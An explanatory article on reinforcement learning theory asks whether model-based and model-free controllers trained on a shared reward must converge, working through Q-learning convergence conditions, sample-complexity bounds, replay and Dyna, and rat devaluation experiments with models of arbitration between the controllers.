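# Whether controllers trained on a shared reward must converge

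## Why two controllers that learn from one reward are expected to agree

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, such as an animal, a robot or a computer program, learns what to do from the results of its actions. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and its task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Psychologists and neuroscientists use reinforcement learning to describe how rats and people learn, and engineers use it to build programs that play games and control machines.

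A controller is a part of an agent that can rate or choose actions by itself. Some agents contain more than one, and two kinds have received most of the attention. A model-based controller learns how the world responds to actions and rates an action by looking ahead to its consequences. A model-free controller stores a number for each action, corrects it after each experience, and looks it up when choosing. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain uses both, calling them "tree search" and "caching" respectively. Two controllers disagree when they rate the same action differently, and they are in conflict when the difference is large enough that they would choose different actions.

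Both kinds of controller learn from the same reward, and there is a simple argument that they must therefore come to agree. In a world with fixed rules, each must eventually learn the correct ratings, so they can conflict only while they are still learning. The mathematics is sound, but it depends on conditions, and many real agents fail to meet at least one of them.

### Reward, value and policy

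A commuter leaving her office each evening can take the tram home or walk to the railway station. The tram is slow but dependable, and riding it has a reward of 6. The walk has a reward of 0. On four evenings in five, she can then take either an express train home, with a reward of 10, or a stopping train, with a reward of 5. On the other evenings, only the stopping train runs.

The office door, the station with an express and the station without one are states, meaning situations in which she has to act. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as walking to the station, then taking the express if there is one and the stopping train otherwise. The value of an action is the total future reward she can expect after taking it.

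Later reward usually counts for less than immediate reward, so the theory uses a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 one step from now is worth 9 now. Discounting also keeps total reward finite in a task that never ends. If no single reward exceeds 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

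An action's value depends on what the agent does afterwards. If the commuter walked to the station and then always took the stopping train out of habit, the walk would be worth only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, less than the tram. To act well, an agent therefore needs the best action values, meaning the value of each action if every later choice is the best available. The walk's best value is 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) = 8.1 and the tram's is 6, so she should walk.

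### One equation with one solution

The sum for the walk is an instance of a general rule, the Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Here *Q\*(s,a)* is the best value of action *a* in state *s*, *r(s,a)* is the immediate reward, and *P(s′ | s,a)* is the probability that the next state will be *s′*. The "max" term is the value of the best action *a′* in that next state, and the sum runs over all possible next states, each weighted by its probability.

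The equation has best values on both sides but exactly one solution, and the case for agreement rests on this uniqueness. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard proof. If two different tables of guessed values are put through the right-hand side, the immediate rewards are identical and cancel, so the results differ only in the later values, multiplied by γ. The largest gap between the tables therefore shrinks to at most γ times its size. But if both tables solved the equation, the right-hand side would leave them unchanged and the gap could not shrink, which is a contradiction. Several policies may tie for best (Watkins and Dayan, 1992, *Q-Learning*), but the best action values are unique.

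The model-based controller's method relies on the same shrinking. The controller starts from any table, computes the right-hand side for every state and action, writes the results into the table, and repeats. Each sweep reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous value. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the starting table lies in the possible range, Belomestny and colleagues show that the error after *k* sweeps is at most γ^k/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this bound is 10 before the first sweep and about 0.05 after fifty.

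All this assumes that the planner has the right probabilities. A learner has to estimate them, most simply by counting. If the commuter has found an express on 157 of 200 evenings, her estimate of its probability is 0.785 and the value of the walk is 8.03. With more evenings, the frequency approaches 0.8 and the value approaches 8.1. Small errors in the model have only a limited effect. As one step of a longer proof, Watkins and Dayan show that two worlds with nearly equal rewards and transition probabilities have nearly equal action values.

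### The model-free route

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, reaches the same values with no model at all. The agent keeps a table with one entry *Q(s,a)* for each action in each state. After taking action *a* in state *s*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in state *s′*, it changes that single entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

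The first two terms in the brackets form the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action according to the current table. Subtracting the old entry gives the error. The step size α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that error the update removes.

Suppose the commuter's entry for the walk is 4, the entries for the trains are already correct, and α is 0.1. On an evening with an express, the target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, the error is 5, and the entry rises to 4.5. On an evening without one, the target is 4.5 and the entry rises only to 4.05. Neither calculation uses the probability of an express. That probability affects learning only through how often each update happens, since an express runs on four evenings out of five.

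Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges, with probability 1, to the best action values. Their conditions are these:

- The world has finitely many states and actions, and the table has a separate entry for each pair.
- The next state and the average reward depend only on the present state and action, through probabilities that never change.
- Rewards are bounded: some fixed number exceeds them all in size.
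- The discount factor is below 1. (The proof extends to undiscounted tasks that are certain to end.)
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state-action pair, the step sizes lie between 0 and 1, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite.

Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy the last condition. A constant step of 0.1 does not, because the squares add up without limit. Even when the entry for the walk has reached 8.1, the next evening without an express lowers it to 7.74, and changes of that size never stop. Steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on fail because their sum is finite. They shrink so fast that the entry would on average keep half of its starting error however long the commuter travelled. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, point out that the step sizes for a pair can have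 an infinite sum only if the agent tries that pair infinitely often, so the condition on step sizes already requires endless trying.

The theorem holds because each update shrinks the error on average. In the example, the target is 9 on 80 per cent of evenings and 4.5 on the rest, which averages 8.1, the correct value. One update reduces the expected gap from 4.1 to 3.69. Early in learning, the entries for later states are wrong too, so the average target is off. But the target is the sum of a real reward, which adds no error, and a stored value multiplied by γ. If no entry in the table is wrong by more than some amount, the average target is wrong by at most γ times that amount. Every entry therefore drifts into a narrower band around its correct value, and once all of them are there, the band narrows again. Endless trying ensures that every entry keeps being updated, and the shrinking step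 sizes average out the luck of particular evenings.

Watkins and Dayan's own proof uses an imaginary card game to show how close the two controllers are. Each experience is written on a card, and the cards are stacked in order, with the newest on top and the initial guesses at the bottom. To take an action in a state, the player goes down from the top to the first card that records that action in that state, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the step size. If it lands heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there and continues with the cards below. If it lands tails, the player discards the card and searches further down. After any number of experiences, the Q-learning table holds exactly the best action values of this game. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and probabilities approach those of the real world. The model-free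 table is therefore always the exact solution of a model of the world, although the learner never builds that model.

In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) recounts a history of errors in this field's proofs, some of them in refereed publications. Zhang used the proof assistant Lean to produce the first machine-checked proof that Q-learning converges when its data come from one continuous run of experience. That proof assumes that the agent follows one fixed policy, which can lead from any state-action pair to any other and does not visit them in a fixed cycle. Watkins and Dayan's proof lets the agent choose its actions by any method, as long as it never stops trying all of them.

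### The argument and its premises

Set out in full, the argument has four assumptions, and the rest is mathematics.

1. **Both controllers estimate the same quantities.** They learn from the same reward, with the same discount factor, over the same states, and both aim at the best action values. This rules out an agent in which one controller receives an extra bonus, discounts the future more steeply, or rates the policy that the agent happens to follow at present.
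2. **The environment is stationary**, with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards. This rules out a changing world, such as a railway that alters its timetable.
3. **The agent tries every action in every state without end.** This rules out limited data, and with it the option that an agent drops after a few bad results.
4. **Each controller can store and compute exact values.** The model-free controller has a separate entry for each pair and suitable step sizes; the model-based controller has a separate estimate for each transition and looks ahead far enough. This rules out approximation error, whether from a table too coarse for the world or from a search that stops early.
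5. Under these assumptions the model-free values converge to a solution of the Bellman equation.
6. So do the model-based values, because the estimated model converges to the true one.
7. The Bellman equation has only one solution, so the difference between the two controllers' values shrinks to zero.

Therefore, wherever one action is better than all the others, both controllers eventually choose it every time, so their conflict is temporary.

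The literature usually presents this argument in condensed form. *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes the two systems as different methods for estimating the same quantities, which is the first premise. The chapter also explains where the fourth premise fails. Searching every path through a large tree of possible futures is impractical, so a real planner explores only some of them. The resulting inaccuracy compounds with each step of search, and more experience does not remove it.

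The third premise is the most demanding. Watkins and Dayan concede that it may look strong, but argue that no method could guarantee finding the best policy from a weaker premise when outcomes depend on chance. In an agent with two controllers, whichever controller is in charge also decides which experiences both receive, so if it avoids the station, neither learns about expresses.

Model-based and model-free learning look most alike when the environment doesn't change. According to Simon and Daw, in *Environmental statistics and the trade-off between model-based and TD learning in humans*, model-free learning finds the best policy almost as quickly as model-based learning in a completely static environment, so its disadvantage must come mainly from change. An agent that allows for change can never be entirely sure of its value estimates, so Daw, Niv and Dayan let the more certain controller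 decide.

The two controllers can agree even with limited data if the agent remembers its experiences. Watkins and Dayan observe that a Q-learner with such a memory can use each experience more than once. With endless replay, it converges to the best values for the sample of the world it has seen, which are also the values a planner would compute from a model estimated on that sample. For the commuter with 157 expresses in 200 evenings, both controllers would arrive at 8.03, which is slightly wrong.

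If two controllers converge to the same values, it makes no difference how the agent weights them, because every weighted average of two equal numbers is the same number. Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (2014) found this in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, where they simulated rats that see a lever shortly before food drops into a tray. Some real rats learn to approach the lever and others the tray. Lesaint and colleagues tried to reproduce this split by giving a model-based and a standard model-free controller different weights in different simulated rats. This failed because both controllers converged to the same values, which favoured the tray, so changing the weights did not change behaviour. For real rats to differ in this way, at least one premise of the convergence argument must be false of them.

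### Agreement on values, on ranking and on behaviour

Two controllers can agree in three senses, and the theorem concerns only the first of them directly.

Two controllers agree on values when they assign the same number to the same action. Suppose the model-based controller values the walk at 8.1 and the tram at 6, while the model-free controller, still learning, values them at 7.2 and 6. Their values for the walk differ by 0.9, but both would choose the walk, so they disagree on values without being in conflict. If the model-free controller's stored value for the walk were 5.5, it would choose the tram, and the two would be in conflict.

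Two controllers agree on ranking if they put the actions in the same order. Suppose there is a third way home, a long bicycle ride with a value of 4. A controller that wrongly has the bicycle at 6.3 and the tram at 6 still chooses the station, so its mistake doesn't affect its choice until the railway closes and it takes the bicycle instead of the tram.

Two controllers agree on behaviour if each, acting alone, would take the same actions equally often. If both always take their top-rated action, they only need to rank the same action first. Many models of animals and people instead use the softmax rule, under which the probability of an action grows with its value, so two controllers can rank the actions identically and still behave differently. With the usual formula and its scale set to 1, a controller that values the station at 8.1 and the commuter's other option at 6 would choose the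 station on 89 per cent of evenings, while one that values them at 7.2 and 6 would choose it on 77 per cent.

An agent that always takes its top-rated action can settle on a choice long before its values settle. The walk beats the tram by 2.1, so a controller will choose the walk if each of its values is off by less than half that gap, 1.05. Convergence guarantees that every error will eventually fall below 1.05 and stay there, though the theorem doesn't specify when. After that the controllers no longer conflict, even if their stored values keep changing slightly for years.

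This reasoning fails when two actions tie. If the tram were also worth 8.1, the two controllers could go on choosing differently forever, however small their errors became. The loss from such a conflict shrinks as their values improve. Belomestny and colleagues show that an agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in total value if it takes the top-rated action according to values that are all within ε (epsilon) of the best ones. This bound falls to zero with ε, but it allows large losses when the future counts heavily. In a task where no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, values run up to 100, and errors of only 0.1 can still reduce total value by as much as 20. Two controllers may therefore store nearly the same values even though one would do much worse than the other if it acted alone.

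## A two-step task in which the disagreement ends

The convergence theorem guarantees that the two controllers will eventually agree, but it doesn't specify when. In a small enough task, the delay is easy to count.

An agent can press a lever or pull a chain. Pressing the lever gives no reward but leads to a food tray, and entering the tray gives a reward of 1. Pulling the chain always gives 0.5. Without discounting, pressing the lever and entering the tray are both worth 1. Both controllers have learned these values, so both choose the lever. Then the food spoils, and entering the tray is worth 0.

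Suppose the agent sees the spoiled food before its next choice. The model-based controller changes one number in its model, the reward for entering the tray. It then computes a total of 0 for the lever, which is less than 0.5, so it immediately switches to the chain. The model-free controller cannot use what the agent has seen, because its stored value for the lever has no link to food and changes only when the agent presses the lever.

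Now let the model-free controller choose, with a step size of 0.1. On each trial it presses the lever and updates the lever's entry, then enters the tray, receives 0 and updates the tray's entry. The first trial leaves the lever's entry where it was, because the target is the tray's stored value, which is still 1. Only the tray's entry falls, to 0.9. On the second trial the lever's entry moves a tenth of the way towards 0.9, which takes it to 0.99. After *n* trials the tray's entry is 0.9^n, and the lever's entry is

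$$Q_n(\text{lever}) = 0.9^n + 0.1\,n \times 0.9^{\,n-1}$$

| Trials since the food spoiled | Tray's entry | Lever's entry | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | lever |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | lever |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.85 | lever |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.74 | lever |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.51 | lever |
| 17 | 0.17 | 0.48 | chain |

The controller therefore makes 17 wrong choices. Each one yields a reward of 0 instead of the 0.5 the chain would have given, so the total loss is 8.5 units of reward.

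In terms of Watkins and Dayan's card game, the formula gives the probability that a coin which lands heads one time in ten will land heads at most once in *n* tosses. To find out that the lever leads to spoiled food, the player needs heads twice, first on a recent card for the lever and then on a recent card for the tray below it. Each further step between the action and the food requires one more heads. The tray's entry drops below 0.5 after 7 trials and the lever's after 17. With a corridor between lever and tray, the lever's entry would take 27 trials.

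The step size matters as much as the length of the chain. At 0.01, the controller would make 168 wrong choices and lose 84 in reward. Even at 1, the largest possible step, it would make two wrong choices. But at that step size its estimates reflect only the latest outcome, so it would perform badly wherever outcomes vary by chance.

After trial 17 the conflict is over, though the disagreement is not. The planner values the lever at 0 and the model-free controller still values it at 0.48. That number stays put unless the agent goes on trying the lever now and then, as the theorem requires. After 50 presses in all it would be 0.03. (An agent that never tries the lever again also cannot find out that the food has become good, a problem for a later section.)

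If the planner controls the agent from the start, the agent makes no wrong choices, but it also never presses the lever, so the model-free entry stays at 1. If the planner ever gave up control, the model-free controller would then make all 17 wrong choices. For the two controllers to agree without those wrong choices, the stored values have to change without new presses.

### Using the same data again

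A standard textbook example has two states, A and B, and eight episodes. One episode starts in A, moves to B with a reward of 0, and ends with another reward of 0. The other seven start in B and end immediately, six with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. The agent makes no choices and only has to estimate the value of each state.

Eight visits to B brought a total reward of 6, so B is worth 3/4. There are two reasonable values for A. One method averages the total reward that followed each visit, which gives 0 because the only visit to A earned nothing. The other fits a model to the data, in which A always leads to B with no reward on the way, so A is also worth 3/4.

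A model-free learner that keeps replaying the eight episodes, without any new data, also arrives at 3/4. Suppose both entries start at 0, the step size is 0.01, and on each pass the learner adds up the corrections from all eight episodes before applying them. Each pass then closes 8 per cent of the gap between B's entry and 3/4, and 1 per cent of the gap between A's entry and B's. After 100 passes, B's entry is almost 0.75 and A's is 0.44. After 500 passes, A's is 0.744.

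As its target for A, averaging uses the total reward that followed A, which only one episode contains, while replay uses the next reward plus the stored value of B, which all eight episodes have helped to set. Replay's corrections stop only when each stored value equals the average next reward plus the average stored value of the next state, taken over the recorded data. That condition is the Bellman equation of the fitted model, so replay ends at the planner's answer.

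The answer 0 fits the eight episodes perfectly and 3/4 does not, but 3/4 is the better forecast if B is the same state however the agent reached it. The replaying learner and the planner agree because they both assume this about B. If passing through A lowers the reward from B, then 0 is the better guess and they have agreed on the wrong number.

Replay can also use experiences that never happened. In the lever task, the planner can simulate a trial because its model already includes the facts that the lever leads to the tray and that the tray now gives 0. If the agent feeds simulated trials to the Q-learning rule, 17 of them change the entries exactly as 17 real ones would, and no reward is lost. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed this kind of agent, called Dyna, in 1990. In a textbook maze with 47 squares, a Q-learner without simulated steps needs about 25 episodes to find a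 near-optimal route. With 5 simulated steps after each real one it needs about five episodes, and with 50 about three.

### Retraining stored values in people

Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014), in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, looked for signs of the same process in students at the University of Texas. Their task, like the lever, asks whether news about a later step reaches an earlier choice. On a black screen, participants chose between two images, A and B. A always led to a green screen and B to a blue one, and each of those screens offered a further choice. The first experiment had four phases:

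1. Participants made 20 choices on the black screen without rewards, to learn where A and B led.
2. They made 20 more for money. A paid 2 cents and B paid 1 cent.
3. They made 30 choices on the green and blue screens only. Green paid 1 or 2 cents, and blue paid 10 or 25.
4. They returned to the black screen for 10 choices and did not see what they earned until the phase was over.

Over both steps, B is worth up to 26 cents and A only 4, but the last phase paid only for the first step, where A earned 2 cents and B earned 1. A planner that looks ahead the correct distance should therefore stay with A. So should a plain model-free learner, because it never experienced a paid choice on the black screen followed by a paid choice on the blue one. A Dyna agent behaves differently because, during the third phase, its model replays the move from B to the blue screen and raises B's stored value. The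 agent still uses that value in the last phase, although the second step no longer counts.

Many participants did move to B. The table gives the share of black-screen choices that went to B in the second and last phases. "Counting" means that participants kept a running count of high-pitched tones while they worked, which takes up working memory.

| Experiment | Condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
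| 1 | no counting | 12% | 56% |
| 1 | counting in phase 3 | 11% | 41% |
| 2 | 30 trials in phase 3, no counting | 12% | 53% |
| 2 | 30 trials, counting | 13% | 33% |
| 2 | 50 trials, no counting | 11% | 45% |
| 2 | 50 trials, counting | 10% | 54% |
| 3 | counting, no rest before phase 4 | 12% | 40% |
| 3 | counting, three-minute rest | 11% | 54% |
| 4A | no counting | 17% | 55% |
| 4A | counting in phase 4 | 12% | 46% |
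| 4B | no counting | 10% | 46% |
| 4B | counting in phase 4 | 8% | 48% |

Counting during the third phase weakened the shift, and either 20 extra trials or a three-minute rest with a Prokofiev piano piece playing restored it. The effect of the rest is the most telling result, because the rest gave participants time but no new information. Gershman and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a simulated Dyna agent that replayed one past experience after each trial in the counting condition and two otherwise.

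One rival explanation is that counting stopped people from learning what the blue screen paid. In the first experiment, those who counted picked the better option in the third phase 70 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for the others. But in the second experiment, the group with 50 trials also learned less well when counting, yet shifted to B just as much. Another possibility is that participants mistakenly planned two steps ahead in the last phase. If so, counting during that phase should have interfered, but it made no reliable difference in Experiments 4A and 4B. The instructions for 4B even stated that earnings did not depend on the second stage.

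The evidence for replay is only suggestive. The effects of counting in the first experiment and of rest in the third both only just reach statistical significance, and the argument against two-step planning depends on finding no difference, in groups of 40 and 92 people. Gershman and colleagues accept that a more elaborate theory of two competing systems might fit their data. The retraining, if that is what it was, also stopped about halfway, at roughly one choice in two. It produced the wrong choice because the stored values had absorbed the planner's two-step estimate, and participants kept using them in a phase where only one step was rewarded.

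### How much more data a model-free learner needs

A plain Q-learner without replay uses each experience once and discards it. Theorists have worked out how many samples such a learner needs in a standard setting, where a simulator supplies one random next state for every action in every state on each round. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner must bring every action value within ε of its optimal value. The number of samples depends heavily on the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that still count. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

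With *S* states and *A* actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples that suffice are

$$\text{model-based: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{plain Q-learning: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

In the worst case, no method can improve on the model-based learner's data requirement. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, established how much data Q-learning needs in the worst case, and built a world with only four states and two actions where it needs that much. When the effective horizon grows from 10 to 100, a model-based learner needs about 1,000 times as much data, and a plain Q-learner about 10,000 times as much. An agent that contains both and trains them on the same experience can therefore have an accurate planner long before it has accurate stored values.

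The extra factor comes from the "max" in the Q-learning target. Suppose two actions are both worth 8, and each stored value is independently 7 or 9 with equal probability. The larger of the two is 9 three times out of four, so the target averages 8.5. The learner passes this excess back to earlier states, where another "max" can add to it. With only one action there is nothing to maximise, and Li and colleagues prove that the model-free method then matches the best possible rate. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, find the same asymmetry in the errors. Their bound on Q-learning's underestimation is tighter than their bound on its overestimation by a factor of the square root of the effective horizon.

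Changes to the algorithm remove the extra factor. At the start of each round, variance-reduced Q-learning freezes a copy of the learner's table and uses a large batch of samples to estimate that copy's average targets accurately. During the round, it uses each new sample only to estimate the difference between the current table and the frozen one. This difference is small, so noise in a single sample matters little. According to Li and colleagues, this method reaches the model-based rate for errors up to 1. Belomestny and colleagues describe a simpler method, averaging the successive tables and using the average as the answer, that also reaches the lower bound. For a learner that follows a single stream of experience with no simulator, variance reduction lowers the dependence on the horizon to the third power (*Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

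The model-based learner is more efficient but needs more memory. Its table of transitions has *S* × *A* × *S* entries, while a Q-learner's table has *S* × *A*. In a world with 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10 million numbers against 10,000. Chen and colleagues call an algorithm model-free only if it stores much less than a full model would take, however much data it has seen. By that definition, a Q-learner that keeps all its experience for replay is no longer model-free, and its agreement with a planner is less surprising. They consider it an open question whether any model-free method can match the model-based rate in every regime.

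These rates assume well-chosen step sizes, and the convergence theorem allows much worse ones. Take a state that always leads back to itself with no reward, so that its true value is 0, and suppose its entry starts too high. With steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which meet every condition of the theorem, halving the error takes about 1,500 updates when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.99 it takes about 2 × 10^30, so a disagreement that is certain to end could last longer than any agent runs. Steps of 1/(1 + (1 − γ)*t*) at update *t* meet the same conditions and halve the error in 100 updates when γ is 0.99. Li and colleagues use steps of this kind.

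How long a conflict lasts also depends on how close the competing actions are in value, since the errors have to fall below half the gap between them. The data needed to reduce the error to ε grows with 1/ε², so a gap ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as much data to resolve, while each wrong choice loses a tenth as much reward. Chen and colleagues derive the same trade-off for repeated choices in a single state. An agent that favours options it is uncertain about will pick an action that is worse by Δ on the order of 1/Δ² times, ignoring logarithms. Its total loss is then on the order of 1/Δ, so given enough time it loses more when the gap is small.

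## The overtrained rat and a world that may change

Psychologists have run the experiment with the lever and the spoiled food on rats since the early 1980s, except that in their version the lever stops delivering food once the food has spoiled.

### A test without food

Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food tray to get a pellet. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the pellet less attractive (devaluation) by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing pellets with illness. When the rat returns to the lever, psychologists call its pressing goal-directed if it presses less than rats whose food is still good, and a habit if it presses as much as they do, even though it would refuse the pellet.

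Daw and colleagues set out to explain a pattern in these results. After moderate training, rats press less once the pellet has lost its appeal, but after extensive training they press as before, which is the overtraining effect. Rats that can earn two different foods with two different actions, such as a lever press and a chain pull, stay goal-directed after extensive training. Entering the tray, the last action before the food, also seems to stay goal-directed, although the evidence is thinner. In the main experiment the effect was significant only after the researchers pooled several groups of rats.

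Damage to particular brain areas can remove one kind of control and leave the other working. Rats without a normal dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn the task almost normally but never form the habit. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, press out of habit after only moderate training. This suggests that a healthy rat has both kinds of control at once.

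The experimenter withholds food during the test so that the rat learns nothing new about what the pellet is worth. In the lever example, the model-free controller changed its choice only after 17 presses, each followed by a visit to the spoiled food, and the test removes those visits. A rat can still learn that pressing no longer produces food, but so can the rats whose food is good, so comparing the groups removes that effect. The test shows the conflict between the two controllers before experience can resolve it, so a rat that keeps pressing is not evidence that the conflict would last.

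In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) tested rats first without food and then with it. Twelve of their rats earned about 1,400 rewards over 15 days, pellets from one lever and a vanilla-flavoured sugar solution from the other. The researchers then paired one of the foods with illness. When the levers delivered no food, the rats showed no significant preference between them. In later 15-minute sessions, when the levers delivered food again, the rats pressed less on the one that gave the food they had come to avoid. Either the new experience corrected their stored values, or encountering the food again gave control to the planner. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but on both, the habit weakened once the rats received the food again.

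### Control by the more certain controller

In the model of Daw and colleagues, reward is either 0 or 1 and comes only at the end of a trial, so the value of an action is the probability that food will follow. Each controller keeps a range of possible values for each action, with a probability for each. The variance of that range is the controller's uncertainty. Uncertainty differs from risk: a lever that pays on half of all presses is risky, but an agent that has established the rate exactly is not uncertain about it. The model works as follows:

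1. The planner learns its model of the task, and also tracks how uncertain each estimate in that model is.
2. When it rates an action, every step of look-ahead adds some noise, because the search is incomplete.
3. The model-free controller corrects its stored ranges much as Q-learning corrects single numbers. Looking a value up adds no noise.
4. For each action, the agent uses the rating from whichever controller has the smaller variance.
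5. The agent chooses among the actions with the softmax rule.

Some invented numbers show how this can produce the pattern in the rats. Suppose that after long training the planner's estimates have a variance of 0.004, each step of look-ahead adds 0.005, and the stored values have variances of 0.010 for the tray and 0.012 for the lever. Rating the tray takes one step, so the planner's variance is 0.009 and it controls that action. Rating the lever takes two steps, so the planner's variance is 0.014 and the stored value controls that action. If the agent spreads the same experience over two actions and two foods, both controllers have less data per action, but the model-free one uses its data less efficiently, so its variance rises more. If the variances become 0.007 for the planner's estimates and 0.020 for the lever's stored value, the planner's variance for the lever is 0.017 and it controls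 that action too.

Daw and colleagues ran the one-lever task 250 times. The controllers began equally uncertain, but the planner's uncertainty fell faster because a single experience immediately affects its ratings of every action. With more training, the stored value became more certain than the planner's estimate for the lever, but not for the tray. In 1,000 runs of the task with two actions, the planner's estimates remained more certain throughout.

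| Action | Training | Do rats respond to devaluation? | Controller in charge in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, one food | moderate | yes | planner |
| Lever, one food | extensive | no | stored values |
| Lever or chain, two foods | extensive | yes | planner |
| Entering the tray | extensive | yes, on thinner evidence | planner |

The fit is qualitative because Daw and colleagues used a simplified version of the task and aimed to reproduce the pattern but not the rats' response rates.

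Their rule gives control to the controller that is likely to be more accurate, but after overtraining and devaluation it picks the wrong one. Devaluation lowers the planner's rating of the lever at once. No new experience has updated the stored value, so it keeps its old level and its small variance. The rule compares only the two variances, so even a very large disagreement between the two ratings does not make the agent reconsider.

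The same rule may explain another odd result. Some actions respond to devaluation only if the rat has tasted the food since it was devalued. The usual explanation is that the planner needs the taste to learn what the food is now worth. Daw and colleagues propose instead that tasting makes the planner more certain and so puts it in control. They predict that rats with a disabled habit system will not need the taste, whereas the usual explanation implies that they will.

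A different rule for choosing between the controllers can also produce the overtraining effect. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) assumes that the planner is always right but slow. The agent plans only if the expected improvement in its choice is worth more than the reward it could have earned in the time that planning takes. Simulated rats with 40 training trials stopped favouring the lever as soon as the food was devalued, while those with 240 kept pressing. When two levers are of equal worth, their stored values never separate clearly, so planning stays worthwhile however long the training. This model predicts that a habit would form if the two foods differed greatly in worth, whereas in the model of Daw and colleagues that difference does not affect which controller takes over.

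The conflict also ends differently in the simulation by Keramati and colleagues. The test without food gradually reduces the average reward to zero, so the simulated rat gives up less and less reward by taking time to plan. The stored values of the two actions also draw closer together, which makes planning more useful. Eventually the planner regains control and the rat changes its behaviour, without ever having received the spoiled food at the lever.

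### An agent that expects change

In Daw and colleagues' model, the agent assumes the task may change without warning, so old observations gradually lose weight. As training continues, both controllers' uncertainty therefore levels off above zero, and their values can settle well short of the true payoffs.

A simple version of such forgetting shows why. Suppose every past observation loses a tenth of its weight with each new one. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so the agent never has more than 10 observations' worth of evidence. Suppose also that it starts with the equivalent of one success and one failure, a common way to represent ignorance, and that this starting assumption keeps its full weight. If food follows every time, the agent's estimate approaches 11/12, or about 0.92. Without forgetting, 1,000 successes would bring it to 0.999.

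The simulated task stayed the same throughout training, so the lasting uncertainty came from the agent's expectation of change. That expectation breaks the convergence argument. The argument requires both a stationary environment and learners that treat it as stationary, because steady forgetting has the same effect as a step size that never shrinks. Two controllers that both forget may each settle at the wrong value, and their errors need not be equal.

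Daw and colleagues nevertheless write that both controllers are "pursuing identical rational ends". They are arguing against theories from economics in which an impulsive, emotional system interferes with a rational one. If the two systems had different goals, perfect information would not resolve their conflicts. In their model the controllers estimate the same quantity, so every conflict has a correct answer, and in the devaluation test the planner gives it. The first premise of the convergence argument therefore holds, but the values need not converge.

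The model has two controllers only because exact calculation is infeasible. An agent that could reason perfectly under uncertainty would not need stored values. Daw and colleagues treat stored values as an extreme approximation that makes computation very simple but may be inaccurate. On this view, the controllers disagree because computing power is limited, and learning alone cannot eliminate the disagreement.

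### How often the world changes

A world that keeps changing produces repeated conflict. If the food at the lever spoils once every 1,000 trials, and the stored values are fully learned each time, the 17 wrong choices take up 1.7 per cent of all trials. If it spoils every 50 trials, they take up 34 per cent. With a step size of 0.01 instead of 0.1, adjusting takes 168 trials, so a controller facing a change every 50 trials would never finish adjusting. When the controller has time to adjust between changes, each conflict ends, as the convergence argument predicts, but the share of trials spent in conflict does not fall as the agent gains experience.

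When the food becomes good again, the two controllers disagree in the opposite direction. If this happens straight after the seventeenth trial, the planner prefers the lever immediately, but the lever's stored value is 0.48, below the chain's value of 0.5. It would take 11 more presses for the stored value to overtake the chain's, and the model-free controller would not make them if it were in charge.

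A larger step size would shorten these conflicts but make the stored values noisier. Simon and Daw worked out how this limits a model-free learner in a changing world. They analysed a choice between two actions. Each action leads with equal probability to one of two end states, and the reward at each end state drifts over time. Let σ (sigma) be the typical drift per step, η (eta) the noise in a single reward, and *d* the difference between the rewards of the two end states. When each learner uses its best possible step size, the average squared errors of its estimates are

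$$U_{\text{planner}} = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\sigma^2+4\eta^2}+\sigma^2}{2} \qquad U_{\text{model-free}} = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\sigma^2+d^2+4\eta^2}+\sigma^2}{2}$$

The two formulas differ only in the term *d*². The planner tracks the reward of each end state separately and then averages the two, because both states are equally likely in its model. The model-free learner uses only the reward that follows its action, which jumps between two levels depending on which end state the action led to. These jumps add noise, so the learner must average over more trials.

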